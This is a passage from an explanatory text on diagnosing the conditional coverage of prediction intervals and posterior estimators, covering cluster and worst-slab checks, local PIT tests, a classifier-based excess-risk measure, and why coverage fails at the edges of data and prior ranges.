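With many inputs, there is often no obvious way to choose groups, so researchers commonly use a clustering algorithm such as *k*-means to group nearby inputs. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) uses ten clusters of about 750 test points and reports the gap between the best and worst coverage. For 90% intervals, the coverage in each cluster has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so even perfect intervals would show a gap of about 3 points. *Colorful Pinball* (2025)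 points out that using more, smaller groups brings the coverage in each closer to the coverage at a single input but makes each estimate less precise.

Braun and colleagues explain why two diagnostics that group cases by something other than the input can mislead. Grouping by interval width is uninformative when all intervals have the same width. Grouping by outcome gives false alarms because even a perfect interval misses the most extreme outcomes, so a group of only those outcomes would have 0% coverage.

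### Worst-slab coverage

Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, search for the worst region instead of choosing groups beforehand. They look at slabs, which are slices of the input space between two parallel planes:

1. Draw a random direction *v* in the input space. They use 1,000 directions.
2. Project every test input onto that direction, which gives one number per input.
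3. Among all ranges of that number that contain at least a chosen share of the test points, find the one with the lowest coverage.
4. Report the lowest coverage over all directions.

With one input, a slab is an interval of *x*. If it must contain at least 10% of the inputs, the worst slab in the constant-width example is the interval from 0.8 to 1 (or its mirror image), where coverage is 72%.

Picking the slab with the lowest coverage out of thousands makes chance dips look like failures, just as reporting only the worst input does. To avoid this, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, find the slab using, for example, 25% of the test data and measure its coverage on the other 75%. If the intervals truly have 90% coverage at every input, the measured coverage then averages 90%, whichever slab the search picks. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark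 for models of tabular data, uses half the test data for each step. It considers only slabs that are defined by a single input and contain at least a fifth of the search data.

Romano and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on the held-out data doesn't show that coverage is right everywhere. The search may miss the worst slab, and a failure in a small ball in the middle of a high-dimensional space takes up little of any slab. The measure also doesn't detect intervals that are too wide.

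### Local versions of the probability integral transform

The diagnostics so far test one nominal level at a time. Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, test the whole predictive distribution at each input. At a fixed *x*, the PIT values of new outcomes are uniform if and only if the predictive distribution there is correct. So for every level *a* between 0 and 1, the probability

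*r*ₐ(*x*) = P(PIT value is below *a*, given *x*)

should equal *a*. With one outcome per input we can't measure this probability directly, but we can estimate it by regression:

1. Compute the PIT value of every test outcome.
2. For each of a grid of levels *a*, record a 1 for each PIT value below *a* and a 0 for the rest.
3. Train a regression model to predict these ones and zeros from the inputs. Its prediction at *x* estimates *r*ₐ(*x*).
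4. At any *x* of interest, average the squared difference between the estimate and *a* over the grid. Call this *T*(*x*).
5. Replace the PIT values with random uniform numbers, repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and see how often *T*(*x*) comes out larger than it did with the real PIT values. This is the p-value at *x*.

Zhao and colleagues recommend first testing the whole model by averaging *T*(*x*) over the test points. If the model fails, the local tests show where, and a plot of *r*ₐ(*x*) against *a* shows how. In the constant-width example, the normal forecast would have 17% of its PIT values at *x* = 1 below 0.05 and another 17% above 0.95, which indicates that the forecast is too narrow there.

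In one simulated example, two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome is normal with mean *x*₁ + *x*₂ and variance 1. One model used both inputs and the other used only *x*₁. Both passed the ordinary PIT test on 200 test points. The overall version of the new test gave a p-value of 0.89 for the model with both inputs and 0.004 for the model with only *x*₁.

The ordinary test did not detect the problem for the same reason it does not detect the climatological forecaster. If a model gives the correct distribution of outcomes given some summary of the input, its PIT values are uniform, even if the summary leaves out something important. Here, the best forecast from *x*₁ alone has mean 1.8*x*₁ and variance 1.36. Its 90% intervals cover 94% of outcomes where *x*₂ equals 0.8*x*₁, but only 82% where *x*₂ is one unit higher.

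The method also works for posteriors. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to infer a galaxy's rotation angle from a simulated 400-pixel image. In the simulation, 90% of galaxies were nearly round and 10% were elongated. The network with the lowest loss on held-out images still failed the overall test, and the local tests showed that most of the problems were with the elongated galaxies. A poor regression in step 3 can miss such failures, so Zhao and colleagues advise choosing the regression method with the lowest validation error.

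### Predicting whether an interval will cover

For a single nominal level, the same idea becomes a classification problem. Each test case gets the label 1 if its interval contains the outcome and 0 if not, and a classifier learns to predict the label from the input. Its predicted probability estimates the coverage at that input.

In *Conditional Coverage Estimation for High-Quality Prediction Intervals*, Huang, Lam and Zhang train a network to output both an interval and an estimate of that interval's coverage. They check the estimates by grouping cases by estimated coverage and comparing each group's average estimate with its actual coverage. This check is easy to compute, but an uninformative estimate can pass it. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 for 95% of inputs and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the rest. The narrowest 95% interval has zero width, so its coverage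 is 100% for the first set of inputs and 0% for the second. An estimate of 95% would be wrong for every input but pass the check perfectly.

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on held-out cases to predict whether an interval contains the true value, then averages the absolute difference between its predicted probabilities and the nominal level. The paper proves that this average approaches the true average deviation as the data grow, if the classifier is good enough. With limited data, though, errors in the classifier count as failures of the intervals, so even perfect 90% intervals would score zero only if the classifier predicted exactly 90% at every input.

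### The excess-risk measure

Braun and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the classifier on how well it predicts. If coverage is 90% at every input, the best possible prediction is always 90%, and no classifier can beat it. A classifier that does better on new cases is therefore evidence that coverage varies or that the average is wrong. Their measure, called the excess risk of the target coverage, is

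excess risk = average loss when always predicting 0.9 − average loss of the classifier.

Squared loss shows what this estimates. Write *p*(*x*) for the true coverage at *x* and *h*(*x*) for the classifier's prediction. The average squared loss of any prediction *q* at *x* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The *p*(1 − *p*) terms cancel in the subtraction, leaving

excess risk = average of (*p*(*x*) − 0.9)² − average of (*p*(*x*) − *h*(*x*))².

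We want the average of (*p*(*x*) − 0.9)². The term subtracted from it cannot be negative, so the measure is a lower bound, and a better classifier brings it closer to the true value. At the end of the range in the constant-width example, where coverage is 0.66, a classifier that predicts 0.75 would contribute 0.058 − 0.008 = 0.050. A bad classifier can make the measure negative, but if coverage is 0.9 everywhere, it can't make the measure positive on average.

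To estimate the average absolute deviation instead, Braun and colleagues use a loss that depends only on whether the classifier predicts coverage above or below 90%. Each test case then adds one of these amounts:

| | Interval contains the outcome | Interval misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts above 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Classifier predicts below 90% | −0.1 | +0.9 |

If the true coverage at an input is 0.66 and the classifier predicts "below", the average contribution is 0.66 × (−0.1) + 0.34 × 0.9 = 0.24, which is the coverage's deviation from 0.9. If it predicts "above", the contribution is −0.24. So the classifier only has to predict whether coverage is above or below 90%, which is much easier than predicting the exact coverage. In the constant-width example, a classifier that puts the boundary at |*x*| = 0.5 instead of 0.6 still recovers 0.089 of the true 0.093.

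The same approach works for any convex measure of deviation *D*(*p*) that is zero at *p* = 0.9 and never negative. Braun and colleagues construct a loss for which the average contribution at *x* is

*D*(*h*) + (*p* − *h*)*D*′(*h*).

This is the height at *p* of the tangent line to the curve *D* at *h*. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so the contribution is at most *D*(*p*).

The lower bound would fail if the classifier were scored on its own training cases, because it could memorise which intervals had missed. Braun and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting. They split the test data into, say, five parts, train a classifier on four, score it on the fifth, and rotate until every case has been scored by a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The bound still holds only on average, so a single estimate can exceed the truth by chance. For 90% intervals and 1,500 test cases,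 the standard error of the absolute version is about 0.008.

**Overcoverage and undercoverage.** Because *D* can be any convex measure, it can also count deviations in one direction only. With absolute deviations, the undercoverage part adds up the deviations where the classifier predicts coverage below 90%, and the overcoverage part adds up the rest. In the constant-width example, each part is 0.047. The two parts are always equal when average coverage is exactly 90%, so the split adds little for well-calibrated conformal intervals. Squared deviations are more informative here. Undercoverage makes up 64% of their total because the failures at the ends are larger.

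### A test in eight dimensions

To compare diagnostics, Braun and colleagues extended the constant-width example to eight inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Only the first input affects the noise. They set the interval's width from 3,000 simulated cases, which gave a true average deviation of 0.098, slightly different from the 0.093 calculated above. They also built perfect intervals from the known noise. Each diagnostic then received 1,500 test cases:

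| Diagnostic | Constant-width intervals | Perfect intervals | Ideal score for perfect intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk, absolute version | 0.091 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Excess risk, squared version | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Average gap across clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.9 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 | 0.9 |

The absolute excess risk was close to the true 0.098 for the bad intervals and within sampling error of zero for the perfect ones. The cluster scores for the two were nearly the same, even with 5,000 test cases. Clustering treats all eight inputs alike, so each cluster mixes cases from the middle and the ends of the one input that matters, and their errors cancel.

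Worst-slab coverage had the opposite problem, indicating a serious failure even when the intervals were perfect. But Braun and colleagues define it using the same data to find the worst slab and to measure its coverage, so this result isn't evidence against Romano and colleagues' version, which uses separate data for each step.

The excess risk is an average over all inputs, so it can miss a severe failure in a small region, and this test doesn't expose that weakness. If coverage fell to 50% for 1% of inputs and was correct elsewhere, the true deviation would be only 0.004, half the standard error with 1,500 cases. A map of the classifier's predictions may still show where the failure is, and one could then test that region with new data.

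### Choosing the classifier

Since the measure is a lower bound, a higher estimate generally means a better classifier. Braun and colleagues used this to compare classifiers on eight real regression datasets, where the true deviation is unknown. They used 40% of each dataset to train a model, 10% to set a single width for the 90% intervals and up to 50% to test the intervals, and repeated this ten times. The table gives each classifier's average estimate as a percentage of the highest estimate any of them reached.

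| Classifier | Absolute version | Squared version | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL v1.1 | 73% | 54% | 16.0 (GPU) |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | 72% | 50% | 9.2 (GPU) |
| CatBoost | 70% | 49% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM | 69% | 46% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67% | 37% | 4.4 |
| Extra trees | 67% | 30% | 3.4 |
| Clusters | 34% | 11% | 0.2 |

The top two classifiers are tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on many tables. CatBoost and LightGBM build a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default because it is fast and loses little accuracy, and the absolute version because it needs less data. The top six classifiers differ little for that version. Using clusters as the classifier roughly halves the estimate, which agrees with the eight-dimensional test.

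### Testing the diagnostic before using it

A cluster gap of 0.016 would look reassuring on a real dataset, and we know it can be misleading only because Braun and colleagues ran the same diagnostic on intervals with a known failure. Simulated data is therefore useful even when the goal is to check a model on real data, because it can show how often a diagnostic raises false alarms and how large a failure must be for the diagnostic to detect it.

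A diagnostic that uses only the inputs and the record of hits and misses can easily be tested on the real inputs with simulated hits. Replacing each hit or miss with a random draw that is a hit 90% of the time imitates perfect 90% intervals. The spread of the diagnostic over many repetitions shows which scores are normal. Lowering the probability of a hit in some region, for example to 66% near the edge, imitates a local failure, and repeated draws show how often the diagnostic detects it. Braun and colleagues used random hits with simulated inputs to show that worst-slab coverage looks worse as the number of inputs grows, even when the probability of a hit is 80% everywhere.

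Zhou and colleagues tested their classifier-based index more thoroughly. They simulated four kinds of data and used the index to rank nine methods for building prediction intervals, with 2,000 cases per run. They then retrained each method on all 2,000 cases, calculated its exact coverage at new inputs, and compared the resulting ranking with the index's. The weighted rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement. With uneven noise, the index identified 92% of the true top three methods. With a linear function and constant noise it identified only 58%, but several methods were almost equally good there, so confusing them made little difference.

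They also tried weaker classifiers, and logistic regression did noticeably worse on nonlinear data because it can only predict coverage that rises or falls steadily along each input. It would not detect the failure in the constant-width example. Coverage there falls by the same amount towards both ends, so the best logistic regression on *x* predicts 90% everywhere. The excess risk would be about zero even though the intervals miss a third of outcomes at the edges.

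## Why intervals fail at the edges of the data range

The constant-width intervals fail at both ends of the range because the noise is greatest there. Coverage can also fall at the edges when the noise is the same everywhere, because a model has data on only one side of an edge. This can make an interval wrong in several ways that need different corrections, so a test should show both where coverage fails and what is wrong with the intervals there.

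### Sorting test points by position

Suppose the training data for the electricity example cover temperatures from −15 to 25 °C, with no days between 8 and 12 °C. It helps to report results separately for four regions:

| Region | Where it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | Away from both ends, with training points nearby | 0 °C |
| Edge band | Within 5% of the range from either end | −15 to −13 °C and 23 to 25 °C |
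| Interior gap | Between training points but far from any of them | 10 °C |
| Outside | Beyond the outermost training points | −25 °C |

A test point's distance from the nearest end of the data range shows whether the point is in the interior, in the edge band or outside the range. It doesn't show whether the point is in a gap within the range, such as the one in Sluijterman's sparse-middle experiment, so one also needs the distance to the nearest training points.

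With several inputs, one can rescale each so that its training range runs from −1 to 1. The largest absolute coordinate of a test point then shows how close the point is to an edge. It is 0 at the centre of the box these ranges form, 1 on a face and above 1 outside. This works badly for correlated inputs, because a point can be inside every separate range and still be far from all the data. For example, if the inputs are temperature and date, a very cold day in July can be such a point. The shells that Wizgall and colleagues use handle such cases better because their distance measure accounts for correlations.

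If test points are spread uniformly over a single input's range, only 10% fall in the two edge bands. Simulated test points are easy to generate, so it makes sense to put equal numbers in every region.

### Separating the centre from the width

To find out what is wrong with an interval, we can compute the standardised error,

*z* = (true value − centre of the interval) / stated standard deviation.

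The true value is *f*(*x*) for a confidence interval and a new outcome for a prediction interval, whose stated standard deviation also includes the noise. Over repeated training, the standardised errors at an input should average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. If the average is not 0, the intervals are centred in the wrong place. If the standard deviation is above 1, they are too narrow, and if it is below 1, they are too wide.

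If the standardised errors are normal with average *b* and standard deviation *s*, 90% intervals have

coverage = Φ((1.645 − *b*)/*s*) − Φ((−1.645 − *b*)/*s*).

With *b* = 1 and *s* = 1, coverage is 74%. It is also 74% with *b* = 0 and *s* = 1.46. Someone who looked only at coverage couldn't tell these cases apart, but widening the intervals by 46% would fix only the case with *b* = 0. In the other it would hide the bias behind intervals that are wider than necessary. (Errors that aren't normal can have the right average and standard deviation and still give the wrong coverage, so it is worth checking coverage too.)

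The bias-eliminated coverage that Morris and colleagues propose serves the same purpose, but standardised errors need fewer runs. After 100 runs, the average standardised error has a standard error of 0.1, so a shift of 0.3 is three standard errors from zero. The same shift lowers coverage only from 90% to 88%, a drop smaller than the standard error of the measured coverage.

The two ends of the range need separate averages. If the bias *b* is 1 at the cold end and −1 at the hot end, the pooled errors have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the intervals look correctly centred but too narrow. A bias that changes within an edge band has a similar effect, so narrow bands or single inputs are best. For a posterior estimator, sorting cases by the true parameter can make even a correct posterior look biased at the edges, because it shrinks towards the prior mean.

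### Data on one side only

Take a straight line that a model fits by least squares to *n* points, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1 and constant noise variance σ². The inputs average zero, so the fitted value at *x* is the average outcome plus the fitted slope times *x*. Noise in the average outcome has variance σ²/*n*. The slope has variance σ² divided by the sum of the squared inputs. Since *x*² averages 1/3 over the range, that is 3σ²/*n*. The two errors are uncorrelated, so

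variance of the fitted line at *x* = (σ²/*n*)(1 + 3*x*²).

When a straight line is fitted by least squares to *n* evenly spaced points with noise variance σ², the variance of the fitted value is σ²/*n* at the centre of the data range and about four times as much at either end. An error in the slope tilts the line about its middle, so it shifts the predictions most at the ends.

For a cubic, the calculation is easiest with the Legendre polynomials:

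*P*₀ = 1, *P*₁ = *x*, *P*₂ = (3*x*² − 1)/2, *P*₃ = (5*x*³ − 3*x*)/2.

Every cubic is a weighted sum of these four. Over evenly spread inputs, the product of any two different ones averages zero and the square of *P*ⱼ averages 1/(2*j* + 1). For large *n*, the fitted weights therefore have uncorrelated errors, with variance (2*j* + 1)σ²/*n*, and

variance of the fitted cubic at *x* = (σ²/*n*)(*P*₀² + 3*P*₁² + 5*P*₂² + 7*P*₃²).

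All four polynomials equal 1 at *x* = 1, so the variance there is (1 + 3 + 5 + 7)σ²/*n* = 16σ²/*n*. At the centre, *P*₁ and *P*₃ are zero and *P*₂ is −1/2, which leaves 2.25σ²/*n*. The variance is about seven times larger at the edge. The table gives it at other inputs, in units of σ²/*n*:

| *x* | Line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (centre) | 1 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 1 (edge) | 4 | 16 |
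| 1.1 | 4.6 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 7.8 | 317 |

For the cubic, most of the increase in variance happens between 0.9 and 1, the last 5% of the range, and the variance doubles again between 1 and 1.1, just outside it. Averaging over a wide edge band would hide much of this increase.

More flexible models have a larger edge effect. For a polynomial of degree *p*, the variance is (*p* + 1)²σ²/*n* at the ends but only (*p* + 1)σ²/*n* on average over the range. Adding inputs also increases the effect. If a linear model has *d* independent inputs, each spread evenly from −1 to 1, the factor 1 + 3*x*² becomes 1 + 3(*x*₁² + … + *x*_*d*²). With ten inputs, the variance at a corner is 31 times that at the centre.

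Intervals fail at the edges when a method doesn't widen them enough to match the larger variance there. The textbook formula for least squares widens them by the right amount, so they keep their coverage. Suppose a method instead gives the cubic's confidence intervals a constant width, based on the correct average variance of 4σ²/*n*. Its 90% intervals then contain the true function 97% of the time at the centre and 59% at the ends, where the standardised errors would average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.

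Ignoring this error barely changes the coverage of a prediction interval. With 100 training points, the fitted cubic's variance at the edge is 0.16σ², where σ² is the noise variance. A 90% prediction interval that allowed only for the noise would still cover 87% of outcomes there.

### Smoothing

Many models estimate the function at an input by averaging outcomes from nearby inputs. Nearest-neighbour methods do this directly, and random forests do something similar. Averaging reduces noise but causes bias, which is usually larger at the edges of the data range.

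In the electricity example, suppose true average use rises by 1 kWh for every degree of cold, from 50 kWh at 0 °C to 65 kWh at −15 °C, the coldest temperature on record. A model estimates the average at each temperature from all days within 4 °C of it. At 0 °C, the warmer and colder days cancel out, so the estimate is unbiased. At −15 °C, all the other days are warmer, by 2 °C on average if they are spread evenly, so the estimate is 2 kWh too low.

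More generally, suppose the model averages over inputs within a distance *h*, and the function has slope *f*′ and second derivative *f*″. For small *h*,

bias in the interior ≈ *f*″*h*²/6

bias at the lower edge ≈ *f*′*h*/2 + *f*″*h*²/6.

At the upper edge, the slope term has the opposite sign. Halving *h* cuts the interior bias to a quarter but only halves the slope term at the edge.

If 40 days are within 4 °C of 0 °C, only about 20 are within 4 °C of the cold edge. With a noise standard deviation of 4 kWh, the estimate at the edge has a standard deviation of 0.89 kWh, so a 90% confidence interval extends 1.5 kWh on either side. The interval has the right width for the noise, but its centre is 2 kWh too low, so it contains the true average in only 28% of runs.

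The standardised errors average 2.2 at the cold end. At the hot end they would be negative, because the model averages in colder days, which have higher use. Pooling the two ends would hide the bias, as described above.

Fitting a straight line to the nearby days, instead of averaging them, removes the slope term. However, at the end of its data a fitted line has four times the variance of an average, which raises the standard deviation at the edge from 0.89 to 1.8 kWh. The interval is therefore twice as wide, but for this function it is centred correctly.

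### Beyond the last data point

Outside the training range, nothing in the data determines a network's output. As *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) explains, the architecture does. Common models behave quite differently there:

- **Decision trees stay flat.** Every input beyond the last split ends up in the same leaf as the outermost training points. Since this is true of each tree in a forest, their disagreement also stays the same however far out one goes.
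- **ReLU networks continue in a straight line.** A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network consists of straight pieces. Far enough out, no more units switch on or off. The disagreement among several such networks grows roughly in proportion to distance, because their slopes differ.
- **Gaussian processes return to their prior**, as the posterior formulas showed, if they use the common kind of covariance that fades with distance.

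The next table applies these rules at −25 °C, 10 °C colder than the coldest training day. All three models correctly estimate 65 kWh at the edge. The trees and the networks both have a standard deviation of 1 kWh there, and the networks' slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 kWh per degree. The Gaussian process has a prior mean of 50 kWh and a prior standard deviation of 10 kWh. Its correlations fall by a factor of *e* every 5 °C, and for simplicity it has no uncertainty at the edge. The true average could keep rising, to 75 kWh, or it could level off at 65 kWh because the heating is already at full power.

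| Model | Estimate (kWh) | 90% confidence interval | *z* if use rises to 75 | *z* if use levels off at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 65 | 63.4 to 66.6 | 10 | 0 |
| ReLU networks | 75 | 71.3 to 78.7 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Gaussian process | 52 | 35.7 to 68.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

None of the intervals covers both possibilities. The trees' interval fails worst when their prediction is wrong, because it doesn't widen at all. The networks' interval widens, but only as much as their predictions differ, and all of them continue the trend. Only the Gaussian process gives an interval that reflects how little is known, though its centre moves back towards 50 kWh and away from the trend.

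Testing a model outside the training range with a single hand-written function would favour whichever model happens to extrapolate the way that function does. A fairer test uses several functions that agree inside the training range and differ beyond it, or draws the true function from a prior.

The model also extrapolates its noise estimates. Many networks output the logarithm of the noise variance, and if that output continues in a straight line beyond the data, the predicted standard deviation grows or shrinks exponentially. For example, if the log variance falls by 0.1 per degree, a predicted standard deviation of 4 kWh at the edge of the data drops to 2.4 kWh ten degrees further out.

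A neural posterior estimator can have too little training data even inside its prior's limits. In one test in *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems*, a network infers a material's conductivity. The true log conductivity is 2.8 prior standard deviations below the prior mean in an inclusion and 2.8 above it in the background. For a normal prior, only about one draw in 400 is that low, so almost none of the training data resembles the test data. Markov chain Monte Carlo can compute how well each candidate fits the data, so the prior only has to allow the right values. The network never evaluates that fit, so the prior has to generate such values often enough for the network to learn from them.

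### Sharp limits in a training prior

In simulation-based inference, researchers usually set the edges by drawing each parameter uniformly between two limits. If the data favor a value near a limit, the correct posterior drops abruptly to zero at that limit. Smooth density models represent such a drop poorly.

Many neural posterior estimators are normalizing flows, which start with a simple distribution, usually a normal one, and stretch and bend it in a series of reversible steps. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes that a flow with finitely many steps can stretch its starting distribution only by a finite amount. In that paper's tests, this limitation left thin bridges of probability between separate peaks. At the edge of a prior, it should turn a sharp drop in probability into a gradual one. A nuclear physics application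 in *Learning Informed Prior Distributions with Normalizing Flows for Bayesian Analysis* (2025) is consistent with this. A flow reproduced one set of distributions very well when most had a single peak far from the prior's limits, but for another dataset it deviated near the limits for a parameter with a broad distribution.

A simple case shows the rough size of the error. Suppose the correct posterior is the upper half of a standard normal distribution, cut off at a lower limit of 0. The crudest smooth model is a single normal distribution, and ordinary training would give it the half-normal's mean and standard deviation, 0.80 and 0.60. The model then places 9% of its probability below the limit, an error called leakage.

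Discarding the draws below 0 removes the leakage but doesn't correct the shape of the distribution. Just above 0, the remaining density is only 38% of what it should be. The 90% interval from the remaining draws contains the true value 82% of the time, and 11% of true values fall below the interval instead of 5%. A flow can fit more shapes than a single normal distribution can, so its errors should be smaller, but they will tend to be in the same direction.

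Ordinary training discourages leakage, which is probability placed outside the prior's limits. All the training parameters are inside the limits, so any probability outside lowers the density at those parameters. Some sequential methods, which simulate in rounds and concentrate on the parameters that suit one observation, don't penalize leakage in this way. In *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-free Inference*, Greenberg, Nonnenmacher and Macke (2019) train a network on multiple-choice questions that ask which of several parameters produced the data. The answers depend only on ratios of densities inside the prior. Multiplying the whole density inside by 0.1 changes none of these ratios, so a network with 90% of its probability outside can have a perfect training score.

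Greenberg and colleagues discard draws that fall outside the prior's range, which gives the correct posterior if the learned density has the right shape inside that range. But when 90% of draws fall outside, it takes ten draws on average to keep one. Other methods gradually narrow the prior around the observation's posterior. *Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* notes that the result of these methods is exact only if the narrower range still contains the posterior.

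Another remedy is to remove the limits by changing the scale. For a parameter θ between *a* and *b*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An efficient likelihood-free Bayesian inference method based on sequential neural posterior estimation*, train the network on

*h*(θ) = ln((θ − *a*)/(*b* − θ)),

which can take any value, and then convert the draws back. No draw can land outside the limits. Xiong and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy compared with cutting off the posterior after training, and for a model of a queue, training sometimes failed without the change of scale.

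The density at the limit can still be wrong after the change of scale. If the correct posterior is uniform and the network fits a normal distribution on the new scale with the correct standard deviation, it puts 5.2% of its probability in the lowest 5% of the range, which is nearly right, but only 0.6% in the lowest 1%. The change of scale therefore confines the error to a much narrower region near the limit.

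### Padding the training range

A more direct remedy is to simulate some parameters outside the limits. Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Don't Cut Corners*, tested this on a problem with a known posterior. The simulator adds normal noise to the parameters, and the region of interest is a box where each parameter runs from −1 to 1. They trained one estimator on 3,000 simulations with parameters drawn uniformly from the box. They trained four others on the same number of simulations, but drew the parameters from padded distributions, which are uniform inside the box and have tails outside it. The tails were normal, exponential, linear or flat (a flat tail makes the box wider). They weighted the training loss to correct for the difference between the distribution of the simulations and the prior assumed in the analysis.

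They scored each estimator by training a classifier to tell its draws from those of the reference posterior. The score is the classifier's error rate, so 0.5 means that the two are indistinguishable, and 0 means that the classifier is always right. The table gives the results for an observation that they simulated from the point (0.8, 0.8), using a standard normal prior:

| Training simulations | θ₁, mean ± standard deviation | θ₂, mean ± standard deviation | Score |
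|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference posterior) | 0.52 ± 0.31 | 1.09 ± 0.30 | 0.500 |
| Box only | 0.35 ± 0.47 | 0.78 ± 0.21 | 0.268 |
| Normal tails | 0.40 ± 0.54 | 0.99 ± 0.29 | 0.424 |
| Exponential tails | 0.40 ± 0.53 | 1.01 ± 0.32 | 0.433 |
| Linear tails | 0.40 ± 0.55 | 0.99 ± 0.29 | 0.441 |
| Flat tails | 0.39 ± 0.55 | 0.94 ± 0.26 | 0.418 |

The means and standard deviations show what went wrong, which can't be seen from the score alone. For θ₂, the estimator trained on the box alone gives a posterior that is centred one reference standard deviation too low and is about a third too narrow. If we treat the posteriors as normal, its 90% interval has only a 52% chance of containing the true value, given the data. Padding the box with normal tails raises this to 86%. For θ₁, the posteriors from all five estimators are too wide, and padding makes this slightly worse.

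In this example, the posterior mean of θ₂ is 1.09, outside the box, and more than 60% of the posterior for θ₂ lies where the unpadded estimator had no training simulations. The interval therefore fails largely because the estimator is extrapolating, and the difficulty of representing a sharp limit may contribute little.

A uniform prior that ends at the box is a better test of the sharp limit, because the correct posterior also ends there. With this prior, the score was 0.356 without padding and between 0.38 and 0.42 with it. Even this smaller gain is hard to explain, because simulations outside the box have zero weight in the loss. In tests at 100 points across the box, however, padding also improved most of the poor scores near the edges under both priors.

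Tirapongprasert and Ho then tested whether more simulations or a larger network would work instead, using four parameters and the normal prior. Increasing the number of simulations from 500 to 10,000 barely changed the drop near the edges, while the padded estimators scored above 0.42 throughout. Making the network eight times as wide didn't help either. This makes sense if the missing information is about parameters outside the box, because no number of simulations inside it can supply that information.

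They also inferred four cosmological parameters from how matter clusters at different scales. At a point near the edge, the score rose from 0.307 without padding to between 0.42 and 0.46 with it. The reference posterior for one parameter, the density of matter, was again centred outside the box, at 0.376 against an upper limit of 0.37.

**More parameters.** Edges matter more as the number of parameters grows, just as they do with more inputs. A point is away from every face only if it avoids the outer 5% at both ends of each range, so the share of a box near a face is 1 − 0.9^*d* for *d* parameters, or 10% for one and 65% for ten. The cost of padding rises for the same reason. With the tail width that Tirapongprasert and Ho used in most tests, each parameter has an 80% chance of being inside its limits, so the share of simulations inside the whole box is about 0.8^*d*:

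| Parameters | Simulations inside the box | Result of padding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | Better near the edges |
| 4 | 41% | Better throughout |
| 8 | 17% | Better near and beyond the edges, worse inside |
| 12 | 7% | No advantage |

With 12 parameters, only about 200 of the 3,000 simulations are inside the box. The need for padding grows with dimension, but in these results the benefit does not grow at a fixed simulation budget, although the paper says it does. By the paper's formula, keeping half the simulations inside a 12-dimensional box would require tails about a quarter as wide, but the paper doesn't report a test with tails that narrow in 12 dimensions.

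### Tests that leave out the edges

Some recent astronomy papers deal with the edge problem by testing coverage only in the inner part of the prior. Payerne, Murray and Simon (2026), in *Simulation-based cosmological inference from optically selected galaxy clusters with Capish*, trained an estimator for six parameters on 60,000 simulations. Its coverage over the full prior was below the nominal level. They suspected that the prior's sharp limits were the cause, so they repeated the test without the outer 2.5% at each end of every parameter's range. They kept only the simulations whose true parameter values were inside this smaller box and discarded all posterior draws outside it. Coverage was then close to nominal.

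This procedure is a valid test of the trimmed posterior. Keeping only the true values inside a smaller box is the same as drawing them from a narrower uniform prior. By Bayes' theorem, the correct posterior under that prior is the original posterior cut off at the smaller box and rescaled. Discarding the draws outside the box leaves samples from this posterior, so a correct estimator still has uniform ranks.

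The argument fails if one trims only the true values. For example, if the data contain no information about a parameter between 0 and 1, the correct posterior is uniform. If the true values come only from 0.1 to 0.9, the 90% interval from 0.05 to 0.95 contains all of them, and the 50% interval contains 62.5%. The correct posterior therefore looks underconfident.

Trimming only the test cases may have affected the results of Cooper, Norregaard and colleagues (2025), who inferred three parameters of the early universe in *Simulation based inference pipeline of the ionization history*. They removed test cases at the edge of the prior so that nobody would mistake one-sided posteriors for bias. That left 1,986 of 3,900 cases, about as many as would remain after cutting 10% from each end of every parameter's range. They don't mention trimming the posterior draws to match. Their rank histograms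 showed slight underconfidence for two of the parameters, which is the direction of error that trimming only the test cases causes. The removal was also unnecessary for the rank test, because correct posteriors give uniform ranks over the full prior even if many of them are one-sided.

A trimmed test can be enough if the posterior for the real data lies well away from the edges. In *Observing the peculiar acceleration of our Solar System with quasar proper motions*, Nguyen and Murray (2026) tested coverage using only draws from the inner 90% of each parameter's range. The parameters that determine the acceleration could lie between −50 and 50 millionths of an arcsecond per year, and their estimates from the real data were all about 10 or less in size, with small uncertainties. The edges hardly matter for these parameters, and their coverage was close to nominal.

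The same model has other parameters for the strength of large-scale noise, and their posteriors spread over almost the whole prior range. Their coverage was clearly wrong even after trimming. Nguyen and Murray attribute this to data that barely constrain these parameters, and argue that the error is harmless because the parameters only absorb noise. But a posterior that equals the prior has perfect average coverage, so uninformative data can't be the whole explanation. A broad, flat posterior with a sharp limit at each end is hard for a flow to represent, which may be part of the cause.

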